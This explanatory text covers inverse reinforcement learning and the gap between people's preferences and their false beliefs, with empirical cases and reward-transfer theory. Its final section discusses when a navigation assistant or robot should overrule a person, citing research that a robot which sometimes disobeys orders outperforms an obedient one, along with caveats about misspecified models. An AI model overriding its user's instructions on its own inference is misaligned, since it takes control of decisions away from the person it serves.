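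In 2011 about 60% of employees would have done better in the high-deductible plan, if they had also made typical use of the tax breaks on the savings account. Only 11% chose it. To see what this implies about attitudes to risk, suppose a family has a 60% chance of gaining $3,750 from the high-deductible plan and a 40% chance of losing $2,500. On average it would gain $1,250. A common measure of risk aversion is the number γ in the utility function −e^(−γx), where x is money. The family turns the plan down if

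0.6 · e^(−3750γ) + 0.4 · e^(2500γ) > 1

which requires γ to be at least 0.00027. Someone with that γ would refuse an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $800. But if the family wrongly thinks that the generous plan has better doctors, and that access to them is worth more than $1,250 a year, it will turn the high-deductible plan down even if it doesn't mind risk at all.

Handel and Kolstad surveyed 4,500 employees soon after they had chosen their plans for 2012, and matched the 1,661 replies to each person's choices and medical claims. The replies, adjusted to match the whole workforce, show that only 35% of employees knew the generous plan and the high-deductible plan covered the same doctors. 12% thought the generous plan covered more, and 47% weren't sure. Of those who knew the truth, 23% had chosen the high-deductible plan, compared with 6% of those who thought the generous plan covered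 more. About the same share of each group would have gained from the high-deductible plan. Among employees in the generous plan, 29% thought the high-deductible plan would take them more than 20 hours of administration a year. Only 6% to 8% of those in the high-deductible plan expected that.

The researchers then estimated risk aversion with and without this information. They also allowed for inertia, the tendency of existing employees to stay in last year's plan, which they measured by comparing existing employees with new ones, who had to choose a plan. The table gives the largest loss the average employee would accept in a 50-50 gamble to win $1,000. Someone indifferent to risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000.

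| What the model allows for | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| Neither inertia nor the survey answers | $367 |
| Inertia | $813 |
| Survey answers | $914 |
| Inertia and survey answers | $920 |

Most of the apparent risk aversion disappears, but how much of the change is attributed to beliefs depends on whether the survey answers or inertia are added to the model first. Adding the survey answers raises the figure by $547 if they go in first, but by only $107 if the model already includes inertia. Inertia and the survey answers overlap because an employee who has never looked at the new plan will stay in her current one and also be unable to describe the alternative.

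The survey answers also capture things other than false beliefs. An employee who dreads paperwork may be right that the high-deductible plan involves more of it, and her choice then reflects a real preference, though not one about risk. Adding only the answers about paperwork to the inertia model gives $891, and adding only the answers about doctors gives $890, so neither set clearly matters more for risk aversion. Employees who were mistaken about doctors valued the high-deductible plan at about $2,300 less than those who knew the truth.

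The company dropped the generous plan in 2013, and the estimates help in judging whether this harmed its staff. An employee who had wrongly believed that the high-deductible plan had fewer doctors could still see the same ones after switching. But the extra financial risk is a real loss, and its size depends on how much people mind risk. For employees who had chosen the generous plan, Handel and Kolstad estimate the average loss from this risk at $511 a year if the model ignores both inertia and the survey answers, $148 if it includes only inertia, and $62 if it includes both.

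Employees answered the survey after choosing a plan, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice. But people who had just joined the high-deductible plan gave much the same answers as those who had been in it for at least a year, which suggests that experience of the plan did not shape their answers. A more serious weakness is the model's assumption that employees' expectations of their medical bills for the coming year match a statistical forecast from their medical records. Only 37% of employees could place even their own family's spending for the past year in the right range. If healthy employees overestimate their future bills, some of the remaining estimated risk aversion is also false belief.

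Handel and Kolstad warn that their result may not carry over to other employers. If employees had underestimated what the high-deductible plan could cost them, correcting for that belief would have raised the estimate of their risk aversion. The staff were also unusual in that three quarters were men and about half earned over $125,000 a year.

### Commuters who had not tried the other route

A strike revealed that some London commuters had been missing a better route, though nobody asked them what they believed. The strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for some or all of 5 and 6 February 2014. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used fare-card records to follow 18,113 people who travelled every normal working morning and had a usual pair of stations. If the usual journey was the best one available, a commuter should have gone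 back to it once the stations reopened.

Most of them did. The researchers examined 6,946 people who had made the same journey every morning before the strike. On the last working day in the data, the share not taking their usual route was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed route during the strike than among those who had not. The comparison is necessary because some people who have always taken the same route will later take a different one by chance.

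One weakness of this figure is that changing route during a strike is partly a choice. Someone who readily looks for an alternative when the trains are bad may be more likely to change again later, whether or not she learned anything. Commuters did not choose which stations would close, and when Larcom and colleagues compared people whose usual station had closed with everyone else, the gap was only 2.6 points. They prefer the larger figure because the smaller one counts people as unaffected if the closed station was where they change trains. Both points are fair, and the true effect probably lies between the two figures.

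Larcom and colleagues think that people misunderstood the network. The Underground's famous map shows how lines connect but badly distorts distances, more in some areas than in others. After the strike, affected commuters tended to be more likely to switch if their home station lay in a badly distorted area. Weaker evidence suggests that people on slow lines were also more likely to switch. The map doesn't show train speeds, but passengers can discover them by trying another line.

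Commuters may instead have known there might be a better route but thought it wasn't worth looking for. To test this, the researchers estimated the value of looking. Affected commuters, including those who went back to their old route, saved an average of about 20 seconds per journey after the strike. The researchers value that saving at about £380 over four years of commuting. A well-informed commuter would therefore decide against trying her most promising alternative only if a single morning's experiment cost her more than £380. That seems implausible, so commuters probably underestimated their chances of finding a better route. The calculation is rough because it takes the value of time from a separate study of commuting and life satisfaction, but the required cost would still seem implausibly high if the saving were worth a quarter as much.

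These commuters resemble the one who had never heard of the ferry. An observer who had fitted a reward function to their journeys in January would have inferred that they preferred the old route, in some cases very strongly, and would have been wrong about a few per cent of them. That is a lower limit, because two days of disruption introduced people to only one or two alternatives, and those who went back to their old route may have been missing others.

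The records stop on 14 February, six working days after the strike, so they can't show that anyone changed for good. They also leave out people who cycled or stayed at home on both strike days, and anyone whose routine wasn't perfectly regular. Larcom and colleagues think leaving out people with less regular routines makes their estimate too low, since people with firm habits are the least likely to change.

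### Pupils and students who misjudge what education pays

The clearest way to show that a belief affects a choice is to correct the belief for a randomly chosen group of people and not for others. Jensen, in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), did this with eighth-grade boys in the Dominican Republic. Many pupils there left school after eighth grade, although people with twelve years of schooling earned 41% more. The boys thought secondary school would add very little to their earnings. Jensen told pupils at randomly selected schools the measured figures. Over the next four years, those pupils completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school than pupils at the other schools.

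An observer who assumed that the boys knew what school was worth would have inferred that they disliked it or cared little about the future. The experiment shows that this inference would have been partly wrong, but also that correcting the belief changed only part of the behaviour. Even the larger estimate is less than a tenth of the four additional years of school available.

Some of the rest was not a preference either. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education* that the poorest households changed their beliefs about as much as the others, but their children did not stay in school significantly longer. These households may have been unable to afford it. If a boy's family cannot afford school, it is not an option for him, just as the tunnel is not an option for the commuter whose van is too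 tall. An observer who assumes that it is will misjudge the boy's preferences, even after measuring his beliefs correctly.

The information about pay may also have influenced pupils in ways other than changing their beliefs about pay. For example, a pupil might feel encouraged when a visiting researcher says that school is worthwhile. The figures were also averages, so a boy from a village with few office jobs could reasonably expect a smaller gain.

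University students have more say in what they study, and tastes matter more in their choices. Wiswall and Zafar (2015), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, asked undergraduates at New York University how likely they were to graduate in each of several subjects, and what they expected to earn with each. They then told the students what graduates actually earned and asked the same questions again.

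Asking each student twice, before and after they see the true earnings figures, makes it possible to separate their taste for a subject from the pay they expect. A comparison between students mixes the two up even when beliefs are measured, because students who like economics may also expect to earn more from it. Suppose one student expects to earn $20,000 a year more with economics than with history, and her log-odds of choosing economics are 2. Another expects no difference, and his log-odds are 0. Comparing them suggests that each extra $10,000 adds one unit to the log-odds, which would leave no role for taste. But when the first student sees the true figures and lowers her estimate by $10,000, her log-odds fall only to 1.8. If her taste hasn't changed, each $10,000 adds only 0.2 units for her, so expected pay accounted for 0.4 of her original 2 units and taste for the other 1.6.

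Wiswall and Zafar found that expected earnings and students' views of their own ability both affected the choice of subject, but differences in taste mattered most. Analysts who ignored the link between taste and expected earnings exaggerated the importance of money. Measuring beliefs therefore made the students' preferences look stronger than they did in a simple comparison, the opposite of what happened with health insurance.

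"Taste" in such a model covers everything the researchers did not measure. If a student avoids engineering because she wrongly expects the classes to be dull, her mistaken belief will look like a distaste for engineering. The students also reported their likely choices before many of them had to choose, and students at one selective private university may be freer than most to follow their interests.

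### Judges and employers

Bail judges in New York decide whether defendants may go home before trial, and the main risk is that a defendant won't come back to court. A judge who detains many people who would have returned may care a great deal about missed court dates, or she may be bad at predicting who will miss them. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that can sometimes distinguish these explanations without asking judges anything.

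A judge who predicts correctly and treats all missed court dates alike will detain the riskiest defendants first. However strict or lenient she is, nobody she releases should be a greater risk than anybody she detains. No one can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back to court, but cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient judges release many people like those whom a strict judge detains. Researchers can use the outcomes of those released to estimate the risk of those detained.

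In an invented example, a strict judge releases half of the defendants in group B, and 10% of those released miss their court date, which is 5% of the whole group. More lenient judges release 90% of comparable defendants, and 12% of those released miss it, or 10.8% of the group. If the remaining 10% would all have missed it too, the total for group B would be 20.8%. The half whom the strict judge detained therefore account for at most 15.8 percentage points, so their average risk is at most 31.6%. If 40% of the people she released from group A missed their court date, she released some people who were riskier than others she detained, which no degree of strictness can explain.

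The pattern could still reflect a preference if the judge minds a missed court date more when the defendant comes from group B. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which characteristics may affect what the judge wants and which may affect only her predictions. Rambachan applied the test to New York's records and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. An observer who assumed that these judges predicted accurately would mistake their errors for special severity towards some defendants. A judge can pass the test and still predict badly, because the bounds on what detained defendants would have done if released are often too wide to reveal her mistakes.

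The same confusion affects research on discrimination, as with the employer at the job fair. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) looked at how economists decide whether discrimination comes from beliefs or from distaste. Economists usually work out how much of the unequal treatment a well-informed employer would practise, and attribute the rest to distaste. Suppose that workers from one group produce $10 of goods an hour and workers from another produce $9, and that an employer offers them hourly wages of $10 and $7. Accurate beliefs explain $1 of the $3 gap, so the other $2 looks like distaste. But if the employer believes that the second group produces only $7 an hour, distaste explains none of the gap.

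Bohren and colleagues reviewed the economics literature on discrimination and found that fewer than 7% of papers had considered inaccurate beliefs. They also showed in an experiment that researchers who ignore such beliefs mistake them for distaste for a group. They recommend asking employers what they believe, or giving them accurate information and seeing whether they change their offers. The second approach can reveal more, because an employer who lacked information should revise his beliefs once he has it, while one who resists correction may have wanted to hold the belief in the first place. His false belief would then be partly a product of his distaste, and it is not obvious which of the two the analyst should name as the cause.

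### How the cases compare

The inferred preference changes most in health insurance, where the average employee seems to refuse quite favourable gambles until beliefs are measured, and then seems nearly indifferent to risk. It also changes considerably for the judges who fail Rambachan's test and for employers with false beliefs. It changes for only a few per cent of the London commuters affected by the strike, and better information closed only a small part of the gap in Dominican schooling. Tastes remain the main explanation for university students' choices after researchers measure their beliefs.

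These cases differ in how directly the choice depends on the belief in question. The two health plans offered the same medical care, so an employee who knew this and had an accurate idea of the paperwork had little reason besides money to prefer either one. University subjects differ in many ways besides pay, and correcting a student's belief about pay doesn't change the other differences. The cases also differ in what else can keep people from acting on a belief. Poor Dominican families believed the new figures but still couldn't act on them, and some employees who would have gained from changing plans may never have reconsidered their choice.

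Experience did not reliably correct mistaken beliefs. Truck drivers received an exact report of their mileage every week and still overestimated it after two years, and London commuters made the same journey hundreds of times without finding the better route. Rust argued that Zurcher had been in the job long enough to know what to expect, but the same argument would have applied to both of these groups. However, the truckers' error did shrink over time, and Zurcher had ten times as long to learn as they did.

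These estimates come only from people who were willing and able to take part, so they could be biased in either direction. If the 37% of employees who answered Handel and Kolstad's survey were better informed than the rest, misunderstanding explains even more than the estimates suggest. Truckers who ignored the weekly message might have been more realistic than those who answered it, or might have given the job less thought. Studies in which researchers change a belief at random have the strongest designs and avoid part of this problem, but each has tested only one or two beliefs. Both schooling studies concentrated on earnings. Pupils may be just as mistaken about whether they would pass the exams, but the researchers did not correct those beliefs.

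## Using an inferred reward under new conditions

People who infer a reward usually want to use it somewhere new. A car company might want to apply what it learned about drivers in one city to drivers in another, and a government might want to know how people would respond to a tax it has never charged. But a reward can explain someone's behaviour perfectly in the original setting and still give bad results elsewhere, especially if the person had a false belief.

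Suppose a company builds a navigation assistant for the commuter, and the assistant infers that her taste for tunnels is 2. Her taste is really 0, and she overestimates the chance of a jam. The assistant plans with the true chance, so it calculates an expected time of 25 minutes for the bridge and 30 for the tunnel. At 0.2 units a minute, it values the bridge at −5 and the tunnel at −6 + 2 = −4, so it takes her through the tunnel every morning. Her trips take five minutes longer on average than they would by the bridge. She did better without the assistant, because she took the bridge on 27% of mornings and lost only 3.7 minutes a trip on average.

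The assistant would also accept up to ten extra minutes for a tunnel in any other place. Suppose she moves to a city without traffic jams, where the tunnel takes nine minutes longer than the road above it. Her false belief about the old bridge no longer matters, and on her own she would choose the road on 86% of mornings, but the assistant would choose the tunnel every time.

### Why a reward can fit in one place and fail in another

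In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential shaping, which was at work in the driver's café example, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Over a sequence of moves, the additions of βΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of the state called the potential, come to

βΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + β[βΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + β²[βΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The person is in s₀ when she plans, so the total for every plan changes by the same amount and the best plan stays the best. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) restate the theorem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and add that no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best plan under all dynamics.

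The trouble starts when the reward depends only on the state and the action, as inferred rewards often do. The addition then has to be an average over the places the action might lead:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under the dynamics p, this lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so softmax choices stay the same. Cao and colleagues prove that there is no further ambiguity when the dynamics and the discount factor are known. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

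But r̃ has the old dynamics built into it. If an agent uses it where the dynamics are p′, the potential cancels only in part, and each action keeps an extra reward of

β Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p′(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′)

This can differ between actions, so it can change which action is best. The original behaviour doesn't limit Φ, so it doesn't limit the size of the error either.

When a person has false beliefs, an inferred reward can end up being used under new conditions even if the world has not changed. Let p̂ be the dynamics she believes in and p the true dynamics. Even an observer who knew p̂ exactly could learn her reward only up to potentials averaged with p̂. Giving that reward to an agent that plans with p has the same effect as moving the agent to a new environment.

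An observer who wrongly assumes that she knows p has a further problem. One reward that fits her behaviour under this assumption is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ [p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value she puts on being in s′. The added term is the future she expects minus the future she ought to expect, and the observer counts it as something she wants. For the commuter, a jammed crossing is worth −8 and a clear one −4. She gives the jam 0.5 too much probability and the clear crossing 0.5 too little, so the term for the bridge is 0.5 × (−8) − 0.5 × (−4) = −2, ignoring discounting over a single trip. An extra dislike of 2 for the bridge has the same effect on her choices as a taste of 2 for tunnels. Under the true dynamics this reward predicts her usual choices exactly, so no test on her usual journey would reveal the mistake.

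### Taking the shaping out of a reward

Fu and colleagues proposed a method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, for learning a reward that contains no shaping. It trains two programs against each other. One tries to tell the demonstrator's moves from a learner's, and the other, the learner, tries to make its moves indistinguishable from the demonstrator's. The first program estimates the probability that a move came from the demonstrator as

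exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), where f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s)

and π is the learner's policy. If training succeeds, f ends up equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. On its own, that would be the log-policy reward again, which makes an agent repeat the demonstrator's actions whether or not they still make sense. But f has two parts. The function h can absorb the shaping, which leaves the reward in g, and engineers can then discard h and give g to an agent in a new environment.

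This works only if the true reward depends on the state alone. If g could also depend on the action, it could contain the averaged potential itself, leaving nothing for h to remove. The dynamics must also link any two states by a chain in which each neighbouring pair could both follow directly from some common state. Under these conditions, Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour gives the right behaviour under any dynamics. Many real rewards depend on actions as well as states. Zurcher's replacement cost, for example, belongs to an action, though an analyst could meet the condition by treating "engine just replaced" as a state.

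In a simulated problem with 16 states and four actions, the version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward. A version that let the reward also depend on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour once the dynamics changed.

The harder test used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. Fu and colleagues inferred a reward from an ant that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A disabled ant using the policy copied from the healthy one scored −58.8. One trained afresh on the inferred reward learned to turn round and crawl with its two working legs, and scored 130.3. Training on the true reward gave 315.5. The inferred reward was therefore good enough to teach the ant a new way of moving, but it led to less than half the score achieved with the true reward.

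These scores are averages over five runs and may be hard to reproduce. *f-IRL* (2020), which used the same test for a rival method, reports running Fu and colleagues' method without matching their results. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) adds a penalty to adversarial methods to discourage rewards from relying on patterns peculiar to some of the demonstrations. It reports better transfer with the penalty than without it in simulated robots with altered dynamics.

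Adversarial IRL would not help with the commuter because, like other methods that learn from recorded transitions, it assumes rational expectations. The ant's demonstrator was a program trained in the same simulation, so it had no false beliefs to separate from its reward. The commuter's reward already depends only on where she is and how long she spends there. Given the value of a minute, the method would still infer that her taste for tunnels is 2.

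### Watching people in several environments

Another remedy is to observe people with the same reward under different conditions. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The same reward has to explain both policies, so for every state and action

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − β Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − β Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

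Each state has two unknowns, the values v₁ and v₂, and there is one equation for each state and action. With two or more actions, there are at least as many equations as unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward, which never affects behaviour.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined "differ enough" as a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics, which a computer can check. The condition held in all 100 of their randomly generated problems. But they also proved that no number of demonstrators is enough if part of the state changes independently of what anyone does, as the weather and share prices usually do. The commuter's choice of route will never show whether she loves sunshine,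 because she can't affect the weather.

An assistant that can't affect the weather either doesn't need to know whether the commuter loves sunshine. Rolland and colleagues show that an inferred reward carries over to a new environment if watching a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. In a simulated grid where wind pushed the agent about, no number of demonstrators was enough to recover the reward, but the reward inferred from four demonstrators, each with a different pattern of winds, was good enough for any other pattern. The commuter's love of sunshine would matter if she asked the assistant which city to live in.

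Both papers assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of how a pair of environments can pass the rank test and still be useless when the number of demonstrations is finite. A person prefers one of two places. In the first environment her actions don't affect where she ends up, and in the second they barely do. She therefore behaves almost randomly in both, and so would someone with the opposite preference. In a third environment, where she can choose whether to stay in the place she likes, an agent that had inferred the opposite preference would mostly leave it.

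Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by an angle θ between two sets of reward changes. Each set contains the changes that behaviour in one of the environments can't reveal. The angle is zero if the sets share any change other than adding a constant to the reward. If the inferred reward explains the demonstrators' behaviour to within ε̂, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times ε̂ / sin²(θ/2). When θ is small, halving it roughly quadruples this bound. In their simulations, demonstrators faced winds from two directions, and the inferred reward transferred better when the winds were stronger.

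The constant in the bound can be enormous because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with how far ahead people look. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no bigger than the noise scale, this factor alone is about two trillion. That is a worst case, and the simulations did far better, but the theorem doesn't establish how many demonstrations a practical application would need.

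They have a more encouraging result for small changes. A reward inferred in one environment works almost as well in a sufficiently similar one, even with a single demonstrator, as long as the size of rewards is limited. This limit rules out the huge offsetting changes in the café example. An observer who knows what a person believes can treat the dynamics she believes in as the first environment and the true dynamics as the second. If her beliefs are only slightly wrong, an agent with accurate beliefs can then use her inferred reward with little loss.

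An observer who can choose the demonstrator's environments needs fewer demonstrations. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first tries each available environment in turn, then picks whichever should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In simulated mazes, a version that skipped the first stage learned as much from 20 demonstrations as an observer who rotated through the mazes learned from 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the places it could reach were equally rewarding. The observer still can't learn parts of the reward that don't matter in any available environment, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove the resulting error.

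All these theorems assume that the demonstrator knows the dynamics of each environment. Suppose an observer follows the commuter to a second city where the journey times are the same but the bridge jams on half of mornings. If the commuter knows this, she takes the tunnel half the time. An observer who assumes her beliefs are correct infers a taste of 0 there and 2 in the first city, and can tell that something is wrong. But if she overestimates the chance of a jam by 50 percentage points in both cities, she takes the tunnel on 88% of mornings in the second city, and the observer infers a taste of 2 again. The two estimates then match, even though both are wrong. Someone who is generally pessimistic about bridges will make the same mistake in every city.

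Both Villin and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their results to imperfect demonstrators, with an extra error that depends on how far the demonstrators fall short. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They assume only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short, and keep every reward consistent with it. If we assume that the commuter's choices are on average no more than one unit (five minutes) a trip worse than the best ones, her taste for tunnels could be anything from −0.4 to 4.7. This range includes the true value, but it is too wide for the assistant to know which route to take. Adding demonstrators narrows the range, but Kim and colleagues study only demonstrators who share the same dynamics, so their results don't show how well the remaining rewards would transfer.

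### Predictions on which every fitting reward agrees

Sometimes the observer doesn't need to know which reward is right. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) point out in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that data may determine the answer to a particular "what if" question even when they can't determine the reward.

The simplest case is a known amount added to the reward while the dynamics stay the same. Any two rewards that fit the original behaviour differ only by shaping. Adding the same amount to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they predict the same new behaviour.

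For example, two rewards fitted the serial reader's choices, one in which giving up is worth 0 and one in which it is worth −1. They give different predictions about whether she would read a chapter announced as the last, because the announcement changes what follows from reading it. But if the publisher starts charging for chapters, and each payment lowers her reward by half a unit, both predict that she will continue 47% of the time.

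Kalouptsidi and colleagues give conditions for telling such questions apart, including for changes in the options available to people. They illustrate these conditions with firms entering and leaving a market and with farmers' use of land, and find in both cases that the data settle some predictions but not others. For predictions that the data don't settle, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to calculate the narrowest range that the data support.

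These results still assume the person's beliefs are known. If the beliefs are false, only some predictions remain correct. The table compares what the commuter would do with what an observer with the wrong account of her would predict.

| Change | Predicted share of tunnel trips | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| A toll on the tunnel, worth 1 unit | 50% | 50% |
| A refund on jammed mornings, worth 1 unit | 68% | 56% |
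| A live picture that shows the bridge is clear | 50% | 12% |
| A move to the city where the tunnel takes nine minutes longer | 55% | 14% |

The observer correctly predicts the effect of the toll because the driver pays it whenever she takes the tunnel, whatever the traffic on the bridge. The refund's value to her, however, depends on how likely she thinks a jam is. The picture replaces her belief and the move makes it irrelevant, so in both cases the observer predicts a preference for tunnels that she doesn't have. In longer sequences of decisions, even a simple charge can lead the observer to a wrong prediction, because its effect depends on how often the person expects to pay it again.

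An observer can also predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about whether people are better off. Suppose the council closes the tunnel. The observer correctly predicts that the commuter will take the bridge, but believes that each trip she would have made through the tunnel is now worse for her by the equivalent of five minutes. In fact, she gets to work five minutes sooner on average.

### Matching old behaviour and predicting new behaviour

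Most field tests of inferred rewards use more behaviour of the kind the rewards were inferred from. In the Pittsburgh taxi study, the reward successfully predicted held-back routes, which showed that it had captured regular patterns in how drivers chose. But the roads and the drivers' knowledge of them were the same as in the routes used for fitting.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a similar test on a much larger scale. Engineers split trips from a two-week period by date and kept 10 million for checking the reward. They counted a recommended route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. For car journeys worldwide, the inferred reward produced exact matches 49.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route adjusted by hand-set penalties. This is the relative improvement of about 16% in "route quality". The 24%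 figure is for mopeds and scooters, and comes from a smaller set of test cities.

The test includes one change of conditions, since the same reward has to work for trips to different destinations. It provides less evidence about changes to the roads. In the test cities, a simple reward based on features such as travel time and distance raised exact matches for cars from 42.7% to 45.5%. The full model reached 50.3%, but most of its parameters are separate adjustments for individual stretches of road, and an adjustment for one road can't help with a new one. The engineers also fitted a separate reward for each region and found that it did worse in other regions. They attributed this to local preferences, but drivers might equally have local knowledge that the map lacks.

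In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fitted their behaviour by assigning the gated stretch a large positive reward. As with the commuter, an error about the world was mistaken for a preference, though here the error was in the map and not in the drivers' beliefs. The reward improved the recommendations because it cancelled the map's error. If someone corrected the map but left the reward unchanged, the model would favour that road too strongly.

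Matching what drivers did also doesn't show that a route was good for them. An assistant that sent the commuter through the tunnel would match her choice on 73% of mornings, while one that sent her by the faster route would match it on only 27%. And the Google Maps trips came from people who were using the app for directions, so the app itself may have suggested some of the matching routes.

Tests of how people respond to a change are rarer. The best known is a 2006 study by the economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin. The Mexican government had begun to pay poor rural families for keeping their children in school, starting in randomly chosen villages. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of schooling decisions to families who had not received the payments and used it to predict the programme's effect. The predictions tracked the experimental results. Although these families received no school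 payments, the wages their children could earn varied. A child at school gives up those wages, so the way families responded to them indicated how they would respond to being paid.

This is much stronger evidence than a match with held-back data, because a model that only reproduced what families had done could not have predicted their response to a payment none of them had received. Economists can't yet check the predictions for Danish car taxes in the same way, because Denmark would have to change its taxes first.

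Even so, as with the toll, predicting the response to a payment is a weak test of assumptions about beliefs. A family that dislikes school and a family that underestimates its value may respond to a payment in much the same way, but they should respond differently to information. A model that attributed low attendance entirely to dislike could do well in the Mexican test, but it would predict that telling pupils what graduates earn has no effect. In Jensen's experiment in the Dominican Republic, that information kept pupils in school longer.

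## Whose beliefs an agent should act on

Suppose the navigation assistant has separated the commuter's wants from her beliefs correctly. It knows that she just wants the quickest journey, and that she thinks the bridge jams on three quarters of mornings. Its own records put the figure at one quarter. It can now do one of three things:

- plan with her reward and its own beliefs;
- plan with her reward and her beliefs;
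- tell her what its records show and let her choose.

These can lead to three different journeys. The commuter can again make the four-minute detour up the hill to look at the bridge before choosing. Suppose also that she trusts the assistant's figure as much as her own and settles on 50% when she hears it. The table gives the expected journey times in minutes.

| Beliefs used | Chance of a jam | Bridge | Tunnel | Hill first |
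|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's | 25% | 25 | 30 | 26.5 |
| Hers | 75% | 35 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Hers after hearing the assistant's figure | 50% | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The bridge is the best route on the assistant's beliefs and the tunnel is the best on hers, but once informed she goes up the hill. Whichever of the two original figures is right, acting on the other makes her trip five minutes longer than the best route, while the hill makes it only 1.5 minutes longer. Informing her works well here because she listens and has a quick way to check. If she had ignored the figure, she would have taken the tunnel as before.

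The software that helped people play Lunar Lander combined the first two approaches, using the player's beliefs to interpret each key press and the real physics to carry it out. It made the game behave as players expected, without needing the player's reward or correcting anyone's beliefs. In Reddy and colleagues' study, players' agreement with the statement "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" rose from 4.58 to 6.00 on a seven-point scale, although the physics had not changed. This approach helps when a person is wrong about what her own action will do next. It would not help the commuter, who is wrong about the bridge but right about the tunnel, because the software would take her through the tunnel if she asked for it.

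### When the agent should overrule a person

The argument for the agent using its own beliefs is that people mostly care about the result, not about the belief behind their choice. The commuter isn't attached to her opinion of the bridge and would be glad to reach work sooner. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over the mince pie in a cafeteria because she doesn't know it is sweet and contains no meat. Someone choosing a snack for her should choose the pie rather than the worse snacks she picked herself.

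In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove a general result of this kind. A person repeatedly gives a robot orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot uses the orders to infer what she wants. If it then takes the action with the highest expected value to her, given what it has inferred, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better unless she never makes mistakes. It must sometimes disobey to gain this advantage. The mistakes in this model are random slips rather than false beliefs, but the same reasoning applies, because an agent that knows how someone goes wrong can do better than by following her orders.

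The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. In the commuter's case, suppose that either her figure or the assistant's is right, and that the assistant gives its own a probability p. Its overall estimate of the chance of a jam is 0.25p + 0.75(1 − p). The bridge is the best choice only if this is below 40%, so p must be above 70%. If p is between 30% and 70%, the assistant should go up the hill. An assistant with good records may well be 70% sure, but the commuter might know about roadworks that started yesterday, so it should treat her disagreement as evidence when it sets p.

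The assistant may also have mistaken a preference for an error. The commuter may be afraid of driving over water. If the assistant's model leaves out that fear, it might conclude that she is overestimating the traffic and drive her over the bridge every morning. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less often than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot obey more.

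In an example adapted from theirs, a robot describes coffee only by its sugar and milk, and assumes that each extra spoonful of one or the other always adds or always subtracts the same amount of value. It can serve a cup with no sugar or milk, one spoonful of each or two spoonfuls of each. A person asks for the middle cup. If a spoonful of each adds value on balance, the robot rates the cup with two of each higher, and if it subtracts value, the robot rates the cup with none higher. No values for sugar and milk make the middle cup the best, so the robot will never have a reason to prefer it, however often she asks for it.

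Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps. They show that a robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate should obey almost any first order, because some set of wants can explain nearly any single order. A robot inclined to refuse first orders should therefore suspect its model and go back to obeying. This test would catch the coffee robot but not the assistant that has no concept of a fear of bridges, because a false belief about traffic fully explains the commuter's choices.

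### Whether there is a preference beneath the error

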